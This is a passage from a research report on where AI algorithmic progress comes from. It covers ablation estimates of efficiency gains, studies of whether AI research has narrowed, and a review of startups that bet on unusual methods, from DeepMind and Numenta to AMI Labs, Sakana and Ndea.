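| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signal | Sine and cosine position signal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
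| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Together, these changes improved models less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once to approximate a 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives an expected 3.55-fold gain for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer should have given a 21.7-fold gain but gave 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part of a system whose parts were designed to work together can make that part look more important than it was.

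They could not easily test other improvements at this size, so they took estimates from earlier studies: a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together with the 7.9 gives about 76 at small scale, which is nearly 300 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

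Gundlach and colleagues compared how transformers and LSTMs improve with compute, training transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for modern transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is compute. When a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must therefore increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match its loss, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

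The components added since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, so their gains seem to be about the same at every scale. The second idea whose value depends on scale is the new balance between model size and data that DeepMind proposed with Chinchilla, which corrected OpenAI's earlier advice. Using published formulas, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this gain is only a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs but 7.3 at 10²³. They assumed that developers had been following OpenAI's advice, which is unclear for many models.

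They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes 352, rebalancing contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

- the total is log₁₀ 3,360 = 3.53
- the transformer is log₁₀ 352 = 2.55, and 2.55/3.53 = 72%
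- rebalancing is log₁₀ 3.7 = 0.57, and (2.55 + 0.57)/3.53 = 88%

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, about a fifth of the total on the same logarithmic scale. Their formula assumed the transformer reduces error by a fixed proportion, so it could not detect a steeper scaling law. They also compared transformers with a mixture of other designs rather than with one standard LSTM.

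The measured annual rate of progress depends on the baseline model and the amount of compute. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, even without new ideas, but shows no efficiency growth relative to ordinary transformers if mixtures of experts are assumed to always halve the compute needed. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an earlier version of the MIT study estimated a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold by 2025, but 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

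Neil Thompson worked on both studies and drew opposite lessons from them. When the first came out, he told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that efficiency gains give more users each year access to performance that had been out of reach. The later paper concludes that new algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the figure of 352 depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slope can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the 22,000 they were trying to explain. The two scale-dependent ideas accounted for most of the gain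 under every variation they tried, so the ranking of ideas is more reliable than the total.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried as hard with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that the Gundlach study shows "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales. Ho finds the study persuasive but not decisive, which seems fairer because the experiment ran for three days on eight chips.

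The gain from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies that estimate this gain at 7 and 20, rather than 2, and in both it rises with compute. If these estimates are right, the transformer and rebalancing account for a smaller share of the total gain, but they strengthen the finding that scale-dependent ideas matter most.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked only at pre-training up to 2023, so their results leave out preference learning and reasoning, although Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gave a gain of roughly 10 on some tests. Even within pre-training, the measure doesn't capture the benefit of FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. A compute-equivalent gain is also a poor way to describe a method that lets a model do something new, such as follow instructions.

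### Better data or better models?

Training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with, may have mattered more than most changes to the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, and newer model designs gave a gain of 3.7.

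The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on much more of the web, and its developers trained a program to pick out text likely to improve a model. This kind of filtering is mostly engineering, so new ideas about how to build AI may explain less of the progress since 2019 than the efficiency figures suggest.

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent, but their own figures suggest considerable overlap. If the gains were independent, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44, but the joint gain they measured, 1.57 a year, compounds to only 15 over six years. They point out that their result may also not hold for large models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter text at all.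 All the designs Patel and Han compared were transformers, so their experiment doesn't measure the value of the transformer itself.

### Could a small group recognise a big idea?

Researchers limited to small experiments may reject methods that help only at large scale. Rebalancing, for example, offered little gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The transformer is a weaker example. Even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, the early transformer had an advantage over an LSTM of a factor of about 6 (7.9 divided by 1.33). A small group could have noticed that, although it would have had no reason to expect a factor in the hundreds. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew how to train a transformer well, which its inventors had to work out.

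Other ideas might have looked useless in small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several known improvements in a small model and found that the ones that depend on scale, all changes to attention, did nothing or made it slightly worse. A group that can't run larger tests may also promote bad ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

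Part of the problem may be careless tuning rather than size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million weights with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the results of models several times larger. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

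Lourie and colleagues then used small experiments to test whether normalisation should come before or after each layer's main calculation, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. Their 1,535 runs therefore used about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion weights. They found that normalising first, which is now standard practice, works better.

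This is encouraging for universities, but the researchers already knew the accepted answer. When they let the two designs have different lowest possible errors, their extrapolation showed the other design eventually doing better. They chose between these forecasts partly by judging which design was easier to tune. They also expect the approach to work for changes to the model but not to the data.

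### The compute behind published methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated what it cost to develop 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper. Half of the methods took less than about 10²¹ FLOPs. Four modern chips, the typical academic allowance, could do that much in about a week at the speed assumed in the previous section. At the same rate:

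- the experiments in the transformer paper (4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs) would take about seven hours
- those in the Chinchilla paper (1.05 × 10²³ FLOPs) would take about two years

The most valuable idea in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis was among those that took the least compute to demonstrate, while the second most valuable took more than most universities had. However, Barnett's compute figures leave out failed and unpublished experiments, including the many variants the transformer team tried but didn't report.

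Barnett classes 29 of the methods as industry work and seven as academic. Six of the seven academic methods took less than 10²¹ FLOPs, compared with 12 of the 29 from industry. This fits the view that universities can compete on ideas that need little compute but rarely on those that need a lot. One of the six, a way of splitting long texts between chips, used little compute in total but needed hardware equivalent to about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

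The split between sectors is a rough guide at best. Developers tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced each method, so the attention mechanism from Montreal gets no separate entry. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352 measures the gain from replacing an LSTM that had no attention, so it combines the value of the Montreal group's idea with what Google added. No experiment has divided that gain between the two.

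Discovering new methods is also taking more compute. Among methods that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2028, enough to keep four of today's chips busy for 20 years. The trend measures the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, because people with plenty of compute have little reason to economise. How far a shortage of compute holds back research at the leading companies "is not publicly established", according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

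Forethought argues that large budgets also make scale-dependent ideas easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that its developers would almost certainly notice. If so, the annual chance that someone else discovers such an idea rises as compute grows, and its first inventor becomes easier to replace. But someone still has to think of trying the idea, and ablations can't measure ideas that nobody tried.

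## Text studies of whether AI research has narrowed

The supply of new ideas depends partly on how many different things researchers are trying. When a method works very well, many of them drop other projects to work on it. Some people fear that this reduces the variety of ideas from which the method's successor must come, and that companies narrow research more than universities do. Analyses of millions of papers show that computer science has concentrated on AI. The evidence that research within AI has narrowed is weaker, and nobody has shown that narrowing delays the next conceptual advance.

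### The argument that success depletes variety

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that a breakthrough combines ideas the dominant method has not yet absorbed. If everyone adopts the dominant method, those ideas die out and fewer remain to combine. Neural networks, for example, were a minority interest for decades before they became dominant.

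To test this, they analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, counted how many papers shared each of these keywords in a given year, and calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly everything. With four keywords and 100 uses:

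- 25, 25, 25 and 25 uses give a coefficient of 0
- 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 0.25
- 10, 15, 25 and 50 give 0.325

In the real data, the coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. This is a clear but moderate shift, roughly the change from the second example to the third.

The Gini coefficient measures how evenly attention is spread, not how varied the subjects are. Adding two new keywords with one use each to the four equal ones in the first example raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.31, even though researchers are now working on more subjects. An increase in small new topics can therefore look like narrowing.

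Lu and colleagues also found about 919,000 occasions when a researcher's main field changed between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of these moves ended in AI. That is only modestly above 50%, the highest share possible if equal numbers had joined and left AI. Since at most 46% of the moves began in AI, the field had a net gain of at least eight for every 100 moves. AI also gained researchers in every year since 1990, so the movement began long before the transformer.

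The probability of moving into AI peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, when most people are in their fifties. The paper calls this "age 31.8", and so describes the people who switch as mid-career.

### Counting the birth and death of ideas

The claim about exhaustion rests on a separate count, in which Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as born when it first becomes established and as dead after three years without being established, though it can become established again later.

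The share of newborn nouns rose after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and fell back each time. The number of living nouns grew towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough, then dropped below it. The drop was slight after AlexNet and steeper after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the ideas from bigger breakthroughs run out faster. They also found that AI gained more new nouns and lost fewer than the rest of computer science, which does not suggest that the field is running out of ideas.

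Counting new nouns is an imperfect way to measure new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were almost certainly established long before 2017, since engineers have written many papers about electrical transformers. The count would therefore miss the most important idea of that year but include the name of a new chatbot. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns. Using phrases helps to capture terms like "attention mechanism", but it still doesn't separate ideas from product names.

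The ceilings are also doubtful. Lu and colleagues fitted a curve with six adjustable numbers to each period. The AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six yearly counts, and a curve that flexible can fit almost any six points.

The most recent figures are even less reliable. The data come from December 2025, when the database was probably still missing many of that year's papers. A noun counts only if it appears in ten papers the following year, so the missing 2025 papers would make the 2024 count too low as well. Lu and colleagues accept that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Researchers have also begun to write with language models, which changes the wording of abstracts even if the research stays the same.

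The same method shows a similar rise and fall in structural biology, first after improvements in cryo-electron microscopy and then after AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The microscopy improvements came mainly from academic work on instruments, so the pattern does not depend on companies. But AlphaFold mostly brought old nouns back into use instead of creating new ones, so a breakthrough can evidently revive neglected ideas rather than exhaust them.

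Even a perfect count would not test the causal claim. Investment and the number of researchers rose sharply over the same years, and either could change what people write about. The data include only three breakthroughs in AI, too few to show whether a loss of variety delays the next one.

### When the narrowing began

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, date the change differently. They took the full text of about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025 and compared the technical terms in 100,000 random pairs of papers from each year. Their distance measure is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade, at an almost constant rate that slowed slightly after 2021. In mathematics and physics it barely changed.

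The date matters because Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the transformer. If variety was already falling steadily in 2015, the transformer did not start the decline and ChatGPT did not speed it up. The gradual spread of deep learning would be a better explanation than the sudden success of one design, and a funder would have less reason to expect each new breakthrough to reduce variety further. Bekkerman and colleagues tested for a change of pace in 2017 and found none, but they had only three yearly figures up to that point and could easily have missed a modest change.

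Some of the decline they measured may come from how people write papers. Their list of the most common terms in 2025 includes the names of several AI conferences, which presumably come mostly from reference lists. The average reference list nearly doubled in length over the decade. When they removed such standard phrases from biomedical papers, most of an apparent decline disappeared, but they did not remove them from computer science papers.

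Both studies also cover all of computer science. According to Lu and colleagues, AI's share of the field's papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. The chance that two random papers are both about AI therefore rose from 16% (0.4²) to over 30% (0.55²). This alone would make computer science look less varied, even if AI research had not narrowed.

Studies of AI papers alone are more relevant to where the next idea about AI will come from, but they are older and disagree. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted about 494,000 papers from AI journals and conferences into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used preprints, including some that apply AI in other sciences, and found that variety rose after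 2012 and levelled off from 2017.

| Study | Papers | Variety over time |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science, 1990–2025 | Steady until 2017, then falling |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science, 2015–2025 | Falling throughout, slightly more slowly since 2021 |
| Zhou, Pan and Ke | AI, 1990–2021 | Rising until about 2012, then falling |
| Klinger and colleagues | AI, up to August 2020 | Rising after 2012, flat from 2017 |

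Neither of the AI studies covers the years since ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) partly fills the gap with 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025 there were 3,720, nearly a fifth of the total. But the conferences also grew so much that papers without that keyword increased from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Some of those papers probably use language models without listing them. Even so, language models seem to have taken a larger share of a growing field without reducing the amount of other work.

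Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for early signs that a topic was about to surge. They fixed their criteria using data up to 2021 and tested them on 2023–2025. The criteria flagged 63% of the topics that surged. Only 27% of the topics they flagged surged, but that is twice the 13.5% rate among all topics. The criteria predict which topics will become popular, and a popular topic isn't necessarily a conceptual advance.

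### The range of company and university research

Klinger and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that companies work on a narrower range of subjects. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 AI papers published after 2015, some from papers with at least one company author and others from papers with none. Papers with company authors were less varied on all nine versions of the study's measures.

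The gap was less clear in a comparison of 188 organisations that allowed for the year and for how many papers each had published. Companies were narrower in eight of nine versions of the comparison, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. Some of the most prominent American universities (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford) were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that smaller universities contribute much of the variety.

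They also suggest that the variety of subjects an organisation studies is a poor guide to whether it has important ideas. Diffusion models, DPO and the transformer all came from organisations on that list. An organisation can concentrate on a few subjects and still have new ideas about them.

Much of the extra range in university research consists of applications, such as medical scans and epidemics, and work on law and ethics. These subjects are valuable, but most are not alternative ways to build AI. However, universities also published relatively more on symbolic reasoning, evolutionary methods and statistical methods other than deep learning, which matters if the successor to today's systems comes from one of those traditions.

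The more recent *Towards Industrial Convergence* examined about 9,250 papers with public code in four areas of AI. It also found that universities covered more topics, and that teams with both university and company researchers combined topics similarly to company teams. Only about 5% of the papers came purely from companies. Companies may also choose partners who already share their interests, so the study can't show that working with a company narrows a university group's research. *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024) reports a similar difference in research on search, where company papers centred on particular platforms and commercial uses.

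Companies work on some subjects that universities neglect. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that prominent company papers on language often dealt with splitting training between chips, saving memory and keeping training stable, which were mostly missing from top university papers. Companies also differ in how many topics they cover. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) found that Microsoft had published on all 15 of the most common topics in language processing, while the software company SAP had concentrated on a few.

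All these comparisons leave out the research that companies keep secret. Klinger and colleagues expected this unpublished work to be mostly applied, so leaving it out would make companies' research look more varied than it is. That was a reasonable expectation in 2020, but the leading companies now also withhold core research, which could be either more varied or less varied than what they publish.

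### Whether concentration is efficient

When researchers concentrate on a method that works, they can share software, chips and trained models, and an improvement by one group helps the others. FlashAttention, for example, was worth developing because nearly everyone used transformers. Klinger and colleagues accept that some variety may be "dysfunctional", such as when researchers keep using an old method because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, say that the focus on ever-larger deep learning models produced remarkable achievements but think it held back progress on problems such as explaining what a model does.

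A choice can be sensible for each researcher and still be bad for the field. Someone who keeps an unpopular method alive bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to whoever uses it later. The way researchers judge work adds to the pressure to use popular methods. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson partly blame standard tests for the rapid decline of support-vector machines, Bayesian networks and other methods around 2014. Deep learning reliably scores higher as models get bigger, and if only record scores get published, the safest project is a small improvement to a proven method. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine learning should value ideas above scores, adds that which method wins often depends on the test set the researchers chose.

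Peer review could also narrow research. Some conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the rest. The stronger the requirement, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. But the simulated reviewers gave far more weight to taste than to quality, so the study shows how the rule might narrow research but doesn't show that it has done so.

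Separate research communities with their own conferences can protect a minority method, but some of these communities are starting to mix. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that active language researchers published about 80% of their papers at specialist language conferences until 2020, but 63% in 2025. The share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. *Extracting Information About Publication Venues Using Citation-Informed Transformers* (2025) found that papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, were becoming more like those at language conferences. This mixing could make the fields more alike, but it could also spread useful ideas between them.

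Both sides have some support from history. Neural networks survived for a long time outside the mainstream, which is a reason to keep researching alternatives. But the transformer appeared only five years after AlexNet, while researchers were moving into deep learning in large numbers, and it developed from the most popular approach to translation. The next advance might likewise come from people working on transformers.

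Funders can also protect alternatives without breaking up the concentration of research. CIFAR's programme for neural networks, for example, had only modest funding. For a funder, the overall spread of topics may matter less than whether each serious alternative has enough people to survive. Klinger and colleagues proposed estimating the minimum number needed, but warned that funders would struggle to tell which unpopular methods deserve money, since the people who know most about them are the ones asking for it.

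## The record of startups and research groups that backed unusual methods

Unpopular methods survive only if someone funds them, and a few organisations exist to do so. Two of these, DeepMind and OpenAI, became leaders of the field. DeepMind's best-known results came more from reinforcement learning, search and computing power than from neuroscience, and OpenAI's success came from an approach it adopted after it was founded. The newer organisations have raised billions of dollars and published little. Several are trying to prove ideas that their founders first proposed at universities or large companies.

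### Where DeepMind's results came from

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when most researchers avoided talking about general intelligence. They hoped to build it by combining machine learning with neuroscience. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. If credit goes to the researchers' employer at the time, the first version of the Atari network, from December 2013, is the only famous DeepMind result that counts as startup work. It played seven games, beating earlier programs at six and an expert human at three.

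The network takes the screen image as input and estimates how much reward will follow each possible move. Its training target for a move is r + γ·max Q, where r and γ are the reward and discount used in temporal-difference learning and max Q is the network's estimate for the best next move. If a move earns 1 point, the estimate for the best next move is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. Christopher Watkins introduced this method, Q-learning, in his 1989 Cambridge thesis. DeepMind made it work with a deep convolutional network.

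In the 2015 version, DeepMind tested what the parts contributed. Experience replay had the best claim of any part to come from brain research, though still a weak one, and removing it lowered scores sharply. Replacing the deep network with a simple linear formula lowered them even more, with the average Breakout score falling from 317 points to 3.

The parts are easier to separate in Go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. Given a board position, AlphaGo Zero's network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores the most promising sequences of moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network learns to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, which improves the next search. This cycle repeats over millions of games.

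AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, while its network without search scored 3,055. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so this gap corresponds to odds of about 210,000 to one. Rémi Coulom had introduced this kind of search in a French Go program in 2006, and a group at University College London published a similar training cycle, using the board game Hex, a few months before AlphaGo Zero. Google supplied the hardware, and the next version, AlphaZero, used 5,000 of Google's chips just to generate practice games. The closest connection to neuroscience is that reinforcement learning drew on research on animals.

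AlphaFold 2 won a protein-structure contest in 2020 with a median score of 92 out of 100. It compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and layers of attention combine many such clues into a three-dimensional shape. The model used no reinforcement learning or game search, and learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited in a public database. Dubach writes in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that the final training run used 128 of Google's chips for 11 days and cost under $1 million. David Baker's university group in Seattle came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within months of hearing DeepMind outline the method. AlphaFold 2's success therefore owed less to compute than DeepMind's success in Go did, and more to a strong team working with decades of public data.

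DeepMind also ran a substantial neuroscience group, but some of its best work used AI to explain the brain. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved their Atari programs by having them predict a range of possible rewards instead of an average. In 2020, with colleagues at Harvard, they found signs that dopamine neurons in mice do something similar. Neuroscience may still have helped DeepMind in ways that no test of a program's components would detect, such as attracting people who wanted to work on general intelligence.

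### Four other early bets

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, of which it eventually received about $130 million. Its founders believed that general intelligence was within reach and that it should benefit everyone, but they had not settled on a method. Many of its prominent early projects used reinforcement learning, including a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. It succeeded instead through the GPT models, which started as a smaller project and depended on Google's transformer.

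Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 on the theory that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. Numenta built a sequence memory in which only a few units are active at a time, and published on it for well over a decade. It also released a widely used benchmark for detecting anomalies in streams of data. No leading AI system uses Numenta's sequence memory, and by 2023 the company was selling software for running ordinary language models more cheaply.

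Dileep George, another Numenta founder, left to co-found Vicarious in 2010 and raised well over $100 million from investors including Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2017 Vicarious published a vision system modelled on the visual cortex, which represents an object's outline and surface separately. The system solved about two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles that one popular service used to block bots, and Vicarious reported that it needed 300 times less training data than deep networks. But Google had already solved that service's hardest puzzles 99.8% of the time with a convolutional network and a lot of data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 for a reported $100 million and divided its staff between a robotics subsidiary and DeepMind.

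The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, shows that a doubtful plan can fail even with ample money. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had proposed to simulate a whole human brain within about ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to the project's narrow aims and management, and the organisers changed both. The project spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases, shared software and two large neuromorphic computers. It also helped fund a more brain-like method for training spiking networks, which a group in Graz published in 2020. The project didn't simulate a human brain, and its AI work has had little influence on the leading systems.

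### Current bets with published research

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build "AI that understands the real, physical world" at AMI Labs (quoted in CNIL, *From language models to world models*). *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes systems that learn from sensory data instead of text alone. IBM reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion.

Its main method is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA converts each video frame into a short list of numbers and predicts the next frame's list instead of its pixels, which avoids wasting effort on details such as leaves moving in the wind. But a network can make perfect predictions without learning anything by giving every frame the same list, such as (0, 0). This has made JEPAs what French Tech Journal calls "notoriously fragile". LeWorldModel, a 2026 paper from LeCun's team, adds a second term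 to the training error, which penalizes the network if the lists don't spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only about 15 million weights and trains on one graphics card in a few hours.

In October, French Tech Journal (2026) described H-JEPA, which extends the idea to several timescales. The paper's five authors all listed AMI as an affiliation, whereas earlier work by AMI's staff mostly had ties to previous employers. The lead author is a New York University doctoral student who joined AMI as an intern in May, so even this paper is partly a university product. LeCun set out the approach in 2022, while at Meta and New York University, and Meta used it in 2025 to control robot arms after training a model on over a million hours of video. AMI's contribution will therefore probably be a better demonstration of an existing idea.

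David Ha, Llion Jones (one of the transformer's inventors) and Ren Ito founded **Sakana AI** in Tokyo in 2023 to develop AI using ideas from evolution and groups of cooperating models. One of its methods mixes the weights of existing models. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, a 3:1 mixture sets it to 0.3. The program tries many mixtures, tests the resulting models, keeps the best and varies them again. Sakana mixed one model that was good at Japanese with two that were good at mathematics. On a Japanese mathematics test, the three original models scored 10%, 18% and 30%, and the best mixture scored 52%.

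Hobbyists were already merging models by hand, and Google averaged several trained models to make Gemma 2 in 2024, so model merging is neither unique to Sakana nor unpopular. In 2025 Sakana proposed a more unusual design, the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the relative timing of units' activity carries information. Sakana is better known for the AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers. An ICLR workshop accepted one of these papers, according to Stanford HAI.

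François Chollet, a former Google researcher, and Mike Knoop started **Ndea** in January 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the search for a short program that explains a few examples. With 100 possible instructions, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, five-step programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to five likely instructions, only 5⁵, or 3,125, remain.

Chollet proposed ARC, a test of such reasoning, while at Google in 2019. He and Knoop helped publish a harder version in 2025 through a separate foundation. These tests are useful, but they aren't a new way to build AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original ARC a month before Ndea's launch, which makes it harder to argue that language models can't do this sort of reasoning.

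**The Thousand Brains Project** is a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, with some money from the Gates Foundation. It follows Hawkins's theory that thousands of small columns in the cortex each learn whole objects and then vote on what they are sensing. Its open-source system, Monty, moves a sensor over an object and stores what it finds at each location. In 2025 the team reported experiments with 77 simulated household objects. Monty stores a new model for each new object, so it doesn't overwrite old ones as a conventional neural network tends to.

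**Astera Institute.** Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, funds this non-profit, which is more like a funder of basic research than a company trying to prove one method. Its neuroscience programme, led by the vision researcher Doris Tsao, studies how the brain constructs its picture of the world. Steven Byrnes, a physicist at Astera, has published a long series of essays on how AI might learn the way the brain does and how to make such a system safe.

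The table compares these organisations with the earlier ones. For the current bets, the last column gives a proposed result that would count as success, because a high valuation or a good product would not show that the founding idea was right.

| Organisation | Founding idea | Main funding | Published results | Outcome, or test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta (2005) | One algorithm throughout the neocortex | Mostly its founders | Sequence memory, anomaly test | Not used in leading systems |
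| DeepMind (2010) | General AI from machine learning and neuroscience | Private investors, then Google | Atari, Go, protein structure | Google's main AI laboratory |
| Vicarious (2010) | Vision modelled on the cortex | Over $100 million, private | Text-puzzle solver | Bought by Alphabet, method not widely used |
| Human Brain Project (2013) | Simulate a human brain | About €600 million, mostly public | Atlases, software, neuromorphic computers | No whole-brain simulation |
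| OpenAI (2015) | General AI for everyone's benefit | Donations, then Microsoft and others | Game programs, GPT models | Leading laboratory, by a method chosen later |
| Sakana AI (2023) | Evolution and cooperating models | Over $300 million, private | Model merging, Continuous Thought Machine | Test: leading developers adopt an evolved design because it beats ordinary training at equal cost |
| Thousand Brains Project (2024) | Many small models that vote | Gates Foundation and others | Monty | Test: a robot learns new objects in cluttered rooms from fewer examples than a deep network needs |
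| Ndea (2025) | Program synthesis guided by deep learning | Private, not disclosed at launch | Its founders' ARC tests | Test: it solves new kinds of problem, beyond puzzles, with less compute than reasoning models |
| AMI Labs (2025) | World models that predict representations | $1.03 billion, private | LeWorldModel, H-JEPA | Test: a machine plans better in unfamiliar places than rivals with the same data and compute |
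| Astera's neuroscience programme | Principles of intelligence from the brain | Jed McCaleb | Essays on brain-like AI | Test: a brain recording leads to an algorithm that engineers lacked and then use |

Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces a newer venture, Oak Lab, which wants AI agents to keep learning from their own experience. In it, Richard Sutton says that "continual backprop" and related ideas can stop networks from forgetting old tasks. His group at the University of Alberta published that algorithm in 2024 to solve a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In one experiment with 2,000 image tasks in sequence, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the last. Continual backprop prevents this by regularly resetting a few little-used units. Oak Lab would need to show that the same agent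 also remembers what it learned before.

### Large investments with nothing published

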